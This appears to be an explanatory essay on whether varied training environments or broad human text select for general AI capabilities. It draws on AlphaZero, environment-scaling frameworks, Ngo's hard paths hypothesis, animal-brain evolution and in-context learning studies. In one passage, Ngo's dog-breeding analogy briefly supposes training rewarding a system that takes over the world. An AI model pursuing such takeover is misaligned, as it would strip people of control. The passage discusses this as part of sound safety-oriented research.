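# How rich must a training environment be to select for general capabilities?

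## What a rich environment is, and why training might select for generality

A machine-learning system acquires its abilities in training, where a program sets it many problems, measures how well it does and adjusts it to do better. The training environment supplies the problems and the feedback, and people call it rich when it is highly varied or demanding. Some environments produce systems with a single skill, while others produce systems with general capability, meaning competence on tasks and under rules that differ from those of training. It is still an open question what makes the difference. The answer bears on how fast AI will advance and whether developers could keep a system safe by limiting what it trains on.

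Games supply the clearest cases of a single skill. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, started with random moves and the rules of a game, and learned by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that within 24 hours it played chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level. DeepMind kept the algorithm and almost every setting the same for all three games, but trained a separate copy for each. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a copy that had mastered chess could not play Go well. Each game also needed its own hand-built input and output layers.

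AlphaStar, a later DeepMind program, played StarCraft II, a war game in which each player commands one of three armies, or races. DeepMind (2019) reported that it reached the game's Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active players. According to TechTalks' *DeepMind AlphaStar* (2019), the company built a separate neural network for each race, so each network was specialised to a single race within a single game.

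Claude Opus 5, a language model from the company Anthropic, started by learning to predict the next word of a text, which looks as narrow a task as choosing the next chess move. But Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) puts its corpus at more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), including prose in many languages, software code and mathematics. In one test, Anthropic gave the finished model unpublished measurements of RNA sequences and asked it to predict how other sequences would score and to design better ones. On both parts, its average result beat three quarters of the 57 human specialists who had taken the test. Its training may have included similar exercises, which is hard to check in a corpus that size, but a chess network could not even take the question as input.

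Opus 5 and AlphaZero differ in size, design and date as well as in training, so comparing them cannot by itself prove that the training environment caused the difference in generality. But the way training works gives a reason to suspect that it did.

### How training selects

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs the network on an example, computes an error, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats this an enormous number of times. The error measures only performance on the training tasks, so training does not favor a solution for also working on other tasks.

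Suppose a developer trains an agent (a system that acts step by step, rather than only answering as a chatbot does) in a mock web shop, with orders such as "buy the cheapest blue shirt". The agent could memorise which item to click for each order, such as the fourth item for order 17. It could always click the top result, which works because this shop sorts by price. Or it could read the prices and compare them, which would work in almost any shop. All three strategies can earn full marks, and unless training includes orders on which the first two fail, the score won't favour comparing prices.

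A perfect training score therefore reveals little about which kind of solution a network has learned. Attri and Guth (2026) showed this in *Memorization in image classification*, using small photographs in ten classes. They trained 20 networks from different random starting points on the true labels, another 20 on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and a third set on images of random pixels. In every condition, the networks came to agree closely on the training images. On new images, the networks trained on true labels still mostly agreed, but those trained on random labels gave increasingly confident answers that contradicted each other, and their accuracy stayed near chance.

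Training could favour the general method because it takes up less of a network's capacity. When examples share a rule, a network can learn the rule once, whereas it has to store arbitrary answers one by one. Attri and Guth found that networks of widely different sizes could fit the true labels of images, while random labels required larger and larger networks as the training set grew. Their fitted curves suggest that with an unlimited supply of images, a network would need to see each one about 10 times to reach 95% accuracy with true labels, and about 35 times with random ones. But even with random labels, a bigger training set meant fewer repeats per image, which contradicts the simplest version of this explanation. Networks evidently don't memorise examples separately, like filling a table row by row, and the cause remains unexplained. These results come from small image classifiers, and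 the figures should not be applied to language models.

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave a more general form of the argument in his interview with Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. In a narrow domain, a system can get by on memorised heuristics, with everything it needs to know stored in its weights. With many environments, long tasks or very little data on each, memorised heuristics are no longer enough, and the system needs a way to do more with limited memory and data. This is the main reason to expect rich environments to select for generality. The argument's weak point is that a large network can hold a great many heuristics, so the environment has to demand more than the network can memorise. How many tasks that takes has to be determined by experiment.

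### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Current language models are trained in two main ways. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token; the error is large when it gave the actual token a low probability. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI writes that RL teaches its reasoning models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

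Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, explain that common RL methods compare several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if all of them fail or all succeed. Several interviewees wanted the model to solve a task at least 2 or 3% of the time before training on it. Pretraining has no such threshold, since every token of text gives some correction.

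Developers combine the two. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes how in unusual detail. The team first trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific writing and other languages, which took most of the computing power. The model then continued the same prediction task on 1.9 trillion tokens chosen more carefully, including records of agents at work. Next, the team used RL to make five specialist copies, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer when appropriate. Each copy interacted with an environment, such as a search engine or a simulated user, and an automatic verifier scored the outcome. Finally, the team merged the weights of the five copies into one model and used worked demonstrations to correct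 remaining gaps.

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that the middle stage is now usual in leading models. In its experiment, adding 500 billion tokens, mostly records of real software work, raised one model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real programs, from 60.7 to 64.5, with later training kept identical. Richness can thus come from the breadth of the text a model is trained on or from the settings in which it later acts, and anyone who claims that "the environment" made a model general has to specify which they mean.

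### Environment, task and trajectory

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, supply a notation that keeps the parts separate. They define an environment as a set of rules that a computer can run:

E = (S, A, T, O, Ω, Y)

In the web shop, S is the set of states the shop can be in, including its stock, prices and basket. A is the set of available actions, such as clicking, typing or calling a tool. T gives the next state after each action, so pressing "buy" lowers the stock by one. O is the set of possible observations, and Ω determines which of them the agent sees in a given state. For example, it might see the web page but not the warehouse. Y is the feedback, such as an error message or a score.

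A task sits inside an environment and leaves those rules alone:

x = (g, c, ρ₀, v)

Here g is the goal (a blue shirt), c the constraints (under £30), ρ₀ the starting situation (an empty basket and today's stock) and v the test of success (a check of the final order). A trajectory is the sequence of observations, actions and feedback recorded in one run: τ = ((o₁, a₁, y₁), (o₂, a₂, y₂), …).

With these definitions, "more training data" can mean three things. Trajectory scaling collects more or better runs at the same orders in the same shop. Task scaling adds orders, such as a waterproof jacket by Friday or three gifts for under £50 in total. Environment scaling adds shops with different rules. In one, there is no search box, so the agent must query a database. In another, items sell out while the agent browses, and in a third, the price appears only at checkout. Zhang and colleagues argue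 that trajectory and task scaling mainly strengthen competence under one set of rules, and that agents need environment scaling to cope when the rules change.

In an awkward borderline case, a generator might fill the shop with thousands of new products and descriptions. This changes much of what the agent reads, but clicking, paying and stock work as before, so Zhang and colleagues would not count it as a change of rules. They count a method as environment scaling only if it produces a new environment that agents can run repeatedly, with altered actions or dynamics. By that test, they class Infinite Web, a system that builds websites for training agents, as task scaling.

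*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar line between new scenarios within a shared way of interacting and new environments with their own transitions, observations and rewards. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions, as a further dimension. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, a new harness would often be a new environment, since it can change what the model observes and what it can do. Harness changes also matter in practice. After merging its five specialists, the K2 Team found that the model had trouble with unfamiliar harness formats.

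In everyday usage, the term is applied more loosely. Barber and Denain report that some developers use "environment" for a single software container with one task, and others for a collection. A copy of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds just one. Two developers who each advertise a thousand environments may therefore offer very different amounts of variety.

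### When a thousand environments amount to one

Zhang and colleagues propose a measure for this problem, the behavioural distance between two environments E and E′:

d(E, E′; H, Π) = sup over π in Π of D( P(z₁…z_H | π, E), P(z₁…z_H | π, E′) )

Each z is one step of the record, made up of an observation, an action and the feedback. π is a way of acting, drawn from the allowed set Π and run for H steps in both environments. D measures how much the probabilities of the resulting records differ between the two environments. "Sup" stands for supremum, in effect the largest value of D that any π in Π produces.

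If the distance is zero, no allowed way of acting can tell the two environments apart within H steps. If a developer wrote the same shop in a thousand programming styles with different database layouts, an agent would have the same experience in each version, so for learning purposes they would all be one environment.

How different two environments appear depends on how long one observes them and which actions one tries. Suppose one shop accepts every order and another refuses each order independently with probability 0.1. Let D be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the two shops in the probability of any event. After one order, D is 0.1. After ten, it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, which is the probability that the second shop has refused at least one order. If no policy in Π ever places an order, D stays at zero however long the test runs.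 Nobody can check every way of acting in realistic software, so any measured value of D is a lower bound.

The measure also has a blind spot in the other direction. A thousand shops with different background colours lie at a distance from each other, because the observations differ, yet one unchanged strategy serves them all. Another of Zhang and colleagues' quantities comes closer to what matters for learning:

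Δ = average over E of | V(E) − V(E₀) |

V(E) is how well the agent does in environment E after a fixed number of steps to adapt, and E₀ is its home environment. The absolute value stops gains in some environments from cancelling losses in others. Varying the background colours would leave Δ near zero for an agent that ignores them, while varying hidden prices would probably raise it. Unlike the behavioural distance, Δ depends on the particular agent as well as the environments.

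### Kinds of richness

Variety of rules is only one of the things people mean by a rich environment. At least six can change separately.

| Kind of richness | What increases | In the web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Number | how many tasks there are | a million orders instead of a hundred |
| Variety of rules | how differently the environments behave | shops with other tools, payment rules or stock |
| Difficulty and length | how much skill and how many steps success takes | furnishing an office over 300 steps |
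| Hidden information | how much the agent must find out or infer | sellers with undisclosed faults in their goods |
| Other agents | how many others act and adapt | rival buyers who learn to bid first |
| Breadth of text | how many subjects, styles and languages the text covers | manuals, reviews and contracts in pretraining |

Increasing difficulty helps only within a range, because a model learns nothing through RL from tasks it always fails. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described a mix in which some tasks start at a 0% success rate, some at 5% and some at 30%, so that the model can begin to solve the hardest ones as training goes on. A developer might drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

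Separating the kinds of richness makes the game programs less puzzling. Chess is very difficult, and AlphaZero learned it by playing against itself, so its opponent improved as fast as it did. But chess has no hidden information, no text and only one set of rules. StarCraft added hidden information and long games, still under one set of rules. Both environments were rich in some ways but had very little variety of rules. These two examples fit the idea that generality depends on variety of rules, but they fit the idea that it depends on text equally well, so they cannot decide between the two.

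### Degrees of generality

General capability also comes in degrees. At the lowest, an agent can handle new instances of a familiar task, such as the same kind of order when the shop stocks different shirts. At the next, it can handle new tasks under known rules, such as returning an item after training only on purchases, in a shop that always had a return button. At the highest, it can handle new rules, such as those of a shop with unfamiliar tools that it must try out to learn how they work.

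AlphaZero was very strong at new instances. Silver and colleagues started matches from each of the 12 most popular human openings, and it beat Stockfish, then a champion chess program, from every one. Its design ruled out new tasks. The network took in a board position and output move probabilities and an expected result, with no input for requesting anything else, such as losing as fast as possible. Playing by new rules, such as those of shogi, required training a new copy from scratch.

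How general a system appears also depends on the help it gets. Ngo told Filan that generality has several aspects besides the range of environments, including the ability to learn a new task from a couple of demonstrations. An agent that fails its first order in an unfamiliar shop but succeeds at its fifth has a kind of generality that a single attempt would miss. This is why Zhang and colleagues measure performance after some steps of adaptation. Test results for "new environments" are incomplete without the number of tries allowed.

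### What scores best and what training can reach

Whether a general solution scores best in an environment is a different question from whether training would ever reach that solution, because training starts from particular initial weights and changes them a little at a time.

Ngo illustrated the gap with dog breeding. In some abstract sense, breeders' choices reward a dog that takes over the world, but in practice breeding does not push dogs' motivations that way. Ngo was talking about motives, but the same gap exists for skills. Suppose that in the web shop, clicking the top result succeeds on 97% of orders and comparing prices succeeds on all of them. Comparing prices scores best, but clicking the top result is easy to discover, and once the agent has learned to do it, only 3% of the orders still push it towards anything better.

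RL can also miss a solution because the agent never finds it by chance. Suppose an order takes twelve correct steps in a row, and an untrained agent gets each step right half the time. It completes the order about once in 4,096 attempts, so a batch of 64 attempts has less than a 2% chance of containing even one success to learn from. If pretraining has already raised the chance of getting each step right to 90%, more than a quarter of attempts succeed, which gives RL many successes to learn from. The shop and the order are the same in both cases, so whether an environment is rich enough depends partly on what the model can already do.

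Chess doesn't reward general capabilities, because knowledge of anything beyond the board wins no games. A large and varied enough collection of shops probably does reward them, and whether training produces them then depends on whether small improvements lead to general capabilities or stop at a collection of tricks. People disagree about how often small improvements lead that far, and Ngo has argued that environments with an easy path to general intelligence may be rare.

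## The view that suitable environments are rare

Ngo argued that easy paths may be rare in the essay *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020), published shortly after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that performs about as well as humans on a wide range of tasks. Forecasters mostly looked at computing power and algorithms, and Ngo thought they were neglecting whether anyone had an environment in which training would produce AGI.

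### Easy paths and hard paths

Ngo asks how far a general system would outscore narrow ones in an environment, and how straightforward the path to a general system is. Both questions concern the loss landscape, which can be pictured as a map where each point is a possible setting of a network's weights and the height of the ground is the error at that setting. Training moves downhill on this map. General systems may occupy the lowest ground, but training reaches them only if the slopes lead there and not into a nearer hollow.

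According to the easy paths hypothesis, AGIs dramatically outperform other systems in many environments where training can reach AGIs by a favourable path. The hard paths hypothesis is that environments rarely lead training straightforwardly to general intelligence, even when they are complex and made up of many separate tasks. If so, most models would get stuck with narrow skills unless designers added particular features. The candidates Ngo mentions include realistic simulations, certain kinds of human feedback, and other agents that learn at the same time.

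A toy model of the web shop shows when the shortcut of clicking the top result blocks the path to comparing prices. Let h be how much the agent relies on clicking the top result, a how well it reads prices and b how well it compares them, each from 0 to 1. Suppose the top result is right for 90% of orders, reading and comparing help only in combination, and each uses up a little of the network's capacity:

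score = 1 − (1 − 0.9h)(1 − ab) − 0.005(a + b)

An agent that reads and compares perfectly scores 0.99, and one that only clicks the top result scores 0.9. If all three numbers start at 0.01, raising h improves the score at a rate of about 0.9, while raising a improves it at only 0.005, because reading prices is nearly useless to an agent that cannot compare them. So h grows first, and once it reaches 1, most orders already succeed. The slope for a then turns negative, training removes what little price-reading the agent had, and the score settles at 0.9. If the top result is right for only 30% of orders, the slope for a stays positive and training reaches the general method. The general method scores best in both shops, but training finds it easily only in the second.

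Ngo assumes that developers will keep using optimisers that work roughly like this downhill walk. The hills would not matter with a perfect optimiser. He also assumes that developers won't build much knowledge into their networks by hand. This follows the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods which exploit more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject.

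### Narrow champions

Ngo's first piece of evidence is the history of AI. Researchers repeatedly took on tasks that seemed to require general intelligence, such as chess, Go and StarCraft, and built systems that were useful for nothing else. He connects this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* gives the accepted explanation: some things seem easy to people because evolution made people good at them, but it never prepared them to multiply large numbers, so even a crude calculator does that better. People's sense of difficulty is therefore a poor guide to which tasks demand general intelligence. Ngo concludes that anyone who believes they have found such tasks should ask how their position differs from that of earlier researchers who believed the same.

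This record is good evidence about single games but weaker evidence about large collections of environments, since AlphaZero and AlphaStar each trained under one set of rules. The hard paths hypothesis covers such collections too.

For those, Ngo relies on the fact that training measures error only on the tasks it includes. Developers can train a network on many tasks, but nowhere near the full range an AGI would have to handle. They can also use regularisation techniques, which discourage the network from fitting the quirks of its training examples. Ngo expected these to help, but nobody could say how preventing that kind of error relates to the much broader generalisation of humans, who can do mathematics even though they didn't evolve to do it.

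The example of mathematics also counts against him. Humans acquired the ability to prove theorems even though natural selection did not reward it. The lack of a direct reward for generality means that developers cannot count on getting it, not that they will fail.

### What the human case proves

One objection is that humans became generally intelligent without anyone designing their environment for the purpose. Ngo replies that only general intelligences can ask how they arose, so they will always find that their own environment was suitable, however rare such environments are. The human case therefore shows that at least one suitable environment exists, but not how common they are.

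In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) work through this reasoning with two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life evolve such brains. In Hard Intelligence, only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life does. Every civilisation in either scenario will observe that its ancestors became intelligent. Because this observation has probability 1 in both scenarios, it doesn't change their relative odds.

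That calculation uses the self-sampling assumption, on which people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of their kind. A rival approach adds the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Someone who started with even odds would then think Non-hard Intelligence 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the alternative, because it leads to that many times more planets with observers like us. Ngo's argument holds under the first approach but largely fails under the second, and Shulman and Bostrom treat the choice between these two leading approaches as unsettled. Even under the second, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than one case per solar system.

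Animals outside the human line provide evidence without this problem, because people would be here to ask the question whether or not octopuses were clever. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and elephants, whose line separated about 100 million years ago, also show sophisticated learning and tool use. Evolving these abilities from a worm evidently did not take extraordinary luck on Earth, unless the worm already had some lucky feature that all its descendants share.

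However, none of these animals reached human-level intelligence. There may be a hard step after crow-like intelligence, or their brains may work in a way that does not extend further, much as a chess program's methods do not extend to other tasks. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record is consistent with human-level intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve, but rules out many particular ways it could have been hard.

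### Animals with human-sized brains

Ngo proposes a thought experiment to separate the effect of environment from that of brain size. Each animal species gets as many neurons as a human has, in a brain that weighs no more than its present one and needs no energy. Its body stays fixed, only the brain's structure and contents evolve, and humans are kept away. Ngo asks how many species would reach general intelligence within about a hundred million years. If easy paths to general intelligence are common, many species should reach it.

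He expects almost all would gain further narrow abilities useful in their surroundings, but most would never do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. Many are too solitary for communication to matter much. Others have bodies that cannot handle complex tools, or might quickly become so good at exploiting other animals that more intelligence would help them little.

Humans, by contrast, had many things that may have helped them evolve general intelligence. Ngo lists large groups, the calories in cooked meat, coordinated hunting, sexual selection (including the possibility of infidelity), long childhoods, teaching, detecting people who broke norms, dexterous fingers, vocal ability and sharp senses. If general intelligence needed all of these together, a suitable environment will be hard to design, especially since the list is probably incomplete.

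The thought experiment relies on intuition, since nobody can run it. Ngo also acknowledges that it doesn't fully escape the selection effect. For example, if sexual selection was essential, many animals would share that advantage because it is ancient, and their success would be weak evidence about artificial environments that lack it.

### What drove the evolution of large brains

Biologists have long debated which parts of an animal's life favour large brains. The social brain hypothesis is that the main pressure comes from living in groups, which involves cooperation and deception, while ecological hypotheses hold that it comes from finding food. The evidence is mixed even among primates. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, combined 44 published analyses and found that social and cooperative behaviour correlated with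 absolute brain volume, while diet correlated with brain size relative to the body. De Petrillo, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *The Evolution of Cognitive Control in Lemurs*, directly tested 39 lemurs from four species on abilities such as holding back an impulse, and found that ecology predicted the results better than social life did.

Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish make a useful comparison because most live alone and die young. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, compared 79 species. Those living in shallow water or on the sea floor, where food is richer and the surroundings more complex, had larger brains. They found no such link between brain size and measures of sociality. So large brains do not always require a rich social life, though Basava and colleagues don't claim that the habitats caused the difference.

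The same work draws on a mathematical model from *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018). In the model, larger brains use more energy but hold more useful knowledge, which an animal can gain alone or from others. Animals evolve to learn mainly by themselves under most conditions, and mainly from each other under a small range. Only a narrow set of conditions leads to a human-like take-off, in which culture and brains keep enlarging each other. This is the closest the biological work comes to the hard paths hypothesis. But "narrow" describes the range of settings in the model, and nobody knows how common those settings are in nature, let alone in training environments.

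Another model suggests that an environment may not need to reward intelligence to produce it. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) reproduces human brain and body sizes when individuals face 60% of their challenges alone against nature, 30% in cooperation and 10% in contests between groups. These proportions come from fitting the model to known brain and body sizes, not from observing how early humans lived. In the model, selection acts on fertility, and large brains evolve as a by-product. Cooperation makes brains smaller, because individuals can rely on each other's skills.

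Brain size is also only a rough proxy for general intelligence. *Selection shapes diverse animal minds* (Leadbeater and Thornton, 2025) describes *Heliconius* butterflies, which evolved much larger mushroom bodies, a brain region involved in learning, probably because they remember long routes between flowers. They have better long-term visual memory than related butterflies but are no better at learning smells. Ngo expected this sort of narrow gain from most animals in his thought experiment, though this is a single case in an insect. Biologists have no agreed list of ingredients that a designer could copy, which supports Ngo's claim of ignorance better than his claim that suitable environments are rare.

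### The replies in 2020

One commenter on *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* objected that environments were not holding the field back. The commenter argued that nobody had struggled with Go because they lacked a good simulator, and that adding more video games would hardly help when agents still did poorly on the existing collections. OpenAI had even trained GPT-3 without needing to go through all its text once. Ngo conceded that the case for a bottleneck in 2020 was much weaker than the case for one in later decades. But he thought slow progress in existing environments was the wrong evidence, because different environments might have brought AGI closer. He suggested imagining that researchers had algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times as much computing power. If they wouldn't know what to train on, environments would become the bottleneck unless someone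 worked on them first.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that GPT-3's limits came from its architecture, the design of the network. Some designs learn more than others from the same data, so a future design might become an AGI when trained on the same text as GPT-3. Ngo agreed that later designs might reason better because they were more powerful in general, but he doubted that researchers would succeed by building in a bias towards reasoning. He thought that what a powerful network learns would still come mostly from its environment.

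Byrnes gave his reasons in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020), an essay about the transformer, the design behind GPT-3. Engineers programmed AlphaZero to search through possible moves. Byrnes estimated that a standard network that had to discover and imitate such a search might run a million times less efficiently. He also expected a transformer's fixed number of layers to limit how long it could deliberate. Current reasoning models get round this limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back. Byrnes had very low confidence in the essay when he published it, and in 2023 he warned readers not to assume that he still agreed with it.

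Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, had considered hard paths a central reason to expect AGI later than many of his colleagues did. GPT-3 changed his mind somewhat, because it showed considerable generality after training on ordinary text, which suggested that designing the environment might not be so difficult. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought, but he still found it plausible that training on language alone would level off before producing real reasoning. He considered GPT-3's skill with language, arguably without reasoning, the same type of evidence as a chess program's skill at chess, although significantly weaker.

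### How the predictions have fared

Language models now reason well enough to compete with specialists on unfamiliar scientific problems, as Claude Opus 5 did with unpublished RNA data, so reasoning was not the barrier that Ngo feared. This does not strictly refute his guess about training on language alone, because developers add RL. In the discussion of his essay, he had suggested marking which passages in GPT-3's text showed good reasoning. Grading a model's own attempts, as RL does, serves a similar purpose, so he was partly right that better feedback would matter.

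He was too pessimistic about tools. He expected that simulations with flexible physical interaction would be very difficult to build, and that the lack of such interaction might hold systems back. Language models largely avoided the problem by acting through existing software, such as search engines and code.

The expectation that environments would become a bottleneck has proved more accurate. Developers now spend heavily on building them, and DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3, Runway's Interactive Worlds, Disney's Alliance with OpenAI* describes them making many simulated environments for a model to practise a narrow set of tasks, such as using a web browser. It adds that a typical human generalises to a much wider range of tasks with far less text and practice. This is roughly what one would expect if generality were hard to achieve. But the same model often trains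 in many of these environments, and their number shows that useful ones are not hard to find, even if each contributes only a little.

Ngo's warning about researchers' confidence also applies to DeepMind, his former employer. He told the physicist Stephen Hsu on the podcast Manifold that DeepMind's leaders had believed intelligence required data from agents acting in a world, so they built complex simulated environments and did very little work on language, which turned out to be the quicker route. Experts had again misjudged which environment would work, as one would expect under the hard paths hypothesis, but the field still found a good one within a few years.

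Text may also be a special case. Byrnes pointed out in 2020 that the evolution of language posed a chicken-and-egg problem, because speaking is of little use until others can understand, and vice versa. A language model skips this stage because it learns from people who already have language. Ngo edited his essay to include this point. The training text records the work of billions of general intelligences, so the model's success shows that there is an easy path from their writing to general capabilities. It remains an open question whether there are also easy paths from environments that contain no products of human thought.

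## The view that broad human text is already rich enough

The web holds records of people translating letters, arguing about politics, diagnosing engine faults and fixing each other's code. Proponents of this view argue that a model has to do some of the same work to predict these records well. If so, a large collection of human text is already an environment with an enormous number of tasks that nobody had to design.

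The rules of text prediction are always the same, because the model predicts the next token whether the text is a recipe or a proof. All the richness of the environment comes from the breadth of the text, so this view conflicts with the claim that generality requires many different sets of rules.

### How prediction contains other tasks

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, made the argument when they introduced GPT-2, the OpenAI model that preceded GPT-3. A language model's probability for a text x is the product of its probabilities for each token s, given the tokens before it:

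p(x) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · … · p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

A system that can do many tasks has to model p(output | input, task), since the same English sentence needs one output if the user wants a translation and another if they want a summary. A single string of text can contain the task, the input and the output, such as a request to translate into French, an English sentence and its French translation. When the training text includes such a string, predicting the French words from the text before them means modeling p(output | input, task). A perfect predictor of text could therefore do every task that the text demonstrates.

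Radford and colleagues found demonstrations of translation in ordinary web pages. In one, a man says he hates the word "perfume" and finds the French "parfum" somewhat better. Suppose one model gives "parfum" a probability of 0.5 at that point, while a model that knows no French gives it 0.001. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability, so the first model's error is lower by log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. Training therefore rewards knowing the translation, even though nobody labelled the page as a translation exercise.

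Researchers had previously assembled the tasks for multitask training by hand, and the two most ambitious efforts used 10 and 17 pairs of a dataset and an objective. Radford and colleagues treated each pair as a single training example, and doubted that anyone could build enough pairs by hand, because learning systems typically needed hundreds to thousands of examples to generalise well.

The argument's weak point is that it assumes a perfect predictor. Only about 10 megabytes of GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text was French, or one part in 4,000. A model could ignore French completely and hardly raise its total error, so training did little to make it learn French. In preliminary experiments, Radford and colleagues also found that large models learned tasks much more slowly from plain text than from explicitly labelled examples.

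### From GPT-2 to current models

GPT-2 learned from about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to in upvoted posts. Radford and colleagues then tested it on tasks it had no specific training for. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, it scored 55, compared with 89 for people. This score matched or beat three of four comparison systems, which had trained on more than 127,000 of the test's own question-and-answer pairs. GPT-2 translated French into English badly, but the researchers were surprised it could translate at all, because they had filtered out non-English pages.

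The model's summaries were hardly better than three sentences picked at random from the article. The researchers requested each summary by adding "TL;DR:" to the article, which internet users write before a short version of a long post. Without it, the score fell by 6.4 points, so the model had learned to associate the abbreviation with summarising.

GPT-3 was much larger. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that it scored 81.5 on CoQA with no examples in the input and 85.0 with several. Across 42 benchmarks, performance rose faster with model size when the input included examples. Picking up a task from examples in the input, while the model's weights stay fixed, is called in-context learning. It matters for generality because a model that learns this way could handle tasks that no web page demonstrates.

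Current models range much further, as Claude Opus 5's RNA results showed, though its training included more than text prediction. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, looked for the contribution of pretraining itself. They took finished models of 0.5 to 32 billion weights, added a little random noise to all the weights, and checked whether the altered model did better. Their measure is

δ(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ]

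Here θ stands for the model's weights, ε for the noise and s for the score on a task, so δ(m) is the chance that a random change to the weights improves the score by at least m. This chance was tiny for small models and rose steadily with size. The tasks covered mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and a change that greatly helped with one often hurt others. Gan and Isola kept the 50 best altered models and chose each answer by a vote among them. This mostly matched or beat standard RL methods that used the same training computation. Some of the improvement came from better formatting of answers.

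A later replication, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), found fewer useful changes. The researchers tried 300 random changes to each of 18 models, kept the 20 per model that did best on one set of school mathematics problems, and tested those on another set. At least some of the 20 still helped in 12 of the models, but on average only a fifth did, so most had done well in the first round by chance.

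Even so, small changes to the weights of many pretrained models can evidently produce useful specialists, as Ngo's easy paths hypothesis would lead us to expect. Gan and Isola traced this to variety in the training data, using a very small network that predicted the next point on a curve. They trained one copy on lines, waves, sawteeth and other shapes, and a second copy on straight lines only. The second copy continued straight lines almost perfectly, but random changes to its weights produced little else. Random changes to the first copy's weights produced many different continuations, including good straight ones. Varied training therefore made the network easier to adapt, although narrow training worked better for straight lines.

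### Which properties of text produce in-context learning

GPT-3's training did not explicitly target in-context learning, so something about text or the network must have encouraged it. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause using handwritten characters instead of words, which let them control the statistics of the data. Their collection had 1,623 characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence showed eight characters with their labels and then one more, whose label the network had to predict.

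Each character normally kept its label throughout training. The network could therefore memorise labels in its weights or, if the character had already appeared in the sequence, look back and copy the label. To test which it had learned, Chan and colleagues showed it four examples each of two characters it had not seen in training, arbitrarily labelled 0 and 1. Memorised labels could not help with these characters, and guessing would get half the answers right.

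Networks learned to look back when the data resembled language in certain ways:

- **Burstiness.** Items came in clusters, as a surname may fill one news article and then disappear for months. In bursty sequences, the character in question appeared three times among the eight examples.
- **Many rare items.** In-context learning improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, which the researchers reached by rotating and flipping the images. It needed burstiness as well.
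- **Changing meanings.** Some characters had several possible labels but kept one within a sequence, as "bank" usually keeps one meaning within a page.

All of these make memorising less useful or looking back more useful. The researchers were surprised that in-context learning also grew stronger when they replaced identical images of a character with drawings of it by different people. The varied drawings made the problem harder, but they hampered memorising more than they hampered looking back.

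In these experiments the network tended to learn one method at the expense of the other, whereas language models both remember facts and learn from examples. Chan and colleagues got both by varying how common each character was, according to

p(x) ∝ 1 / x^α

where x is a character's rank, with 1 for the commonest, and α sets how unequal the frequencies are. At α = 0 every character was equally common, and the network only looked back. When α was high it only memorised the common ones. At α = 1 it did both well, and word frequencies in natural languages also follow this formula with α near 1. With 12,800 characters, the ten commonest would then make up about 29% of all appearances, while the character at rank 10,000 would appear about once in 100,000. The network had plenty of practice to memorise the common ones but had to look back for the rest. The best value of α may differ in other training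 set-ups.

The network's design mattered as well as the statistics of the data. Chan and colleagues trained recurrent networks, an older design, on the same sequences with the same number of weights, and these never did better than guessing. This supports Byrnes's point that different designs can learn different things from the same data.

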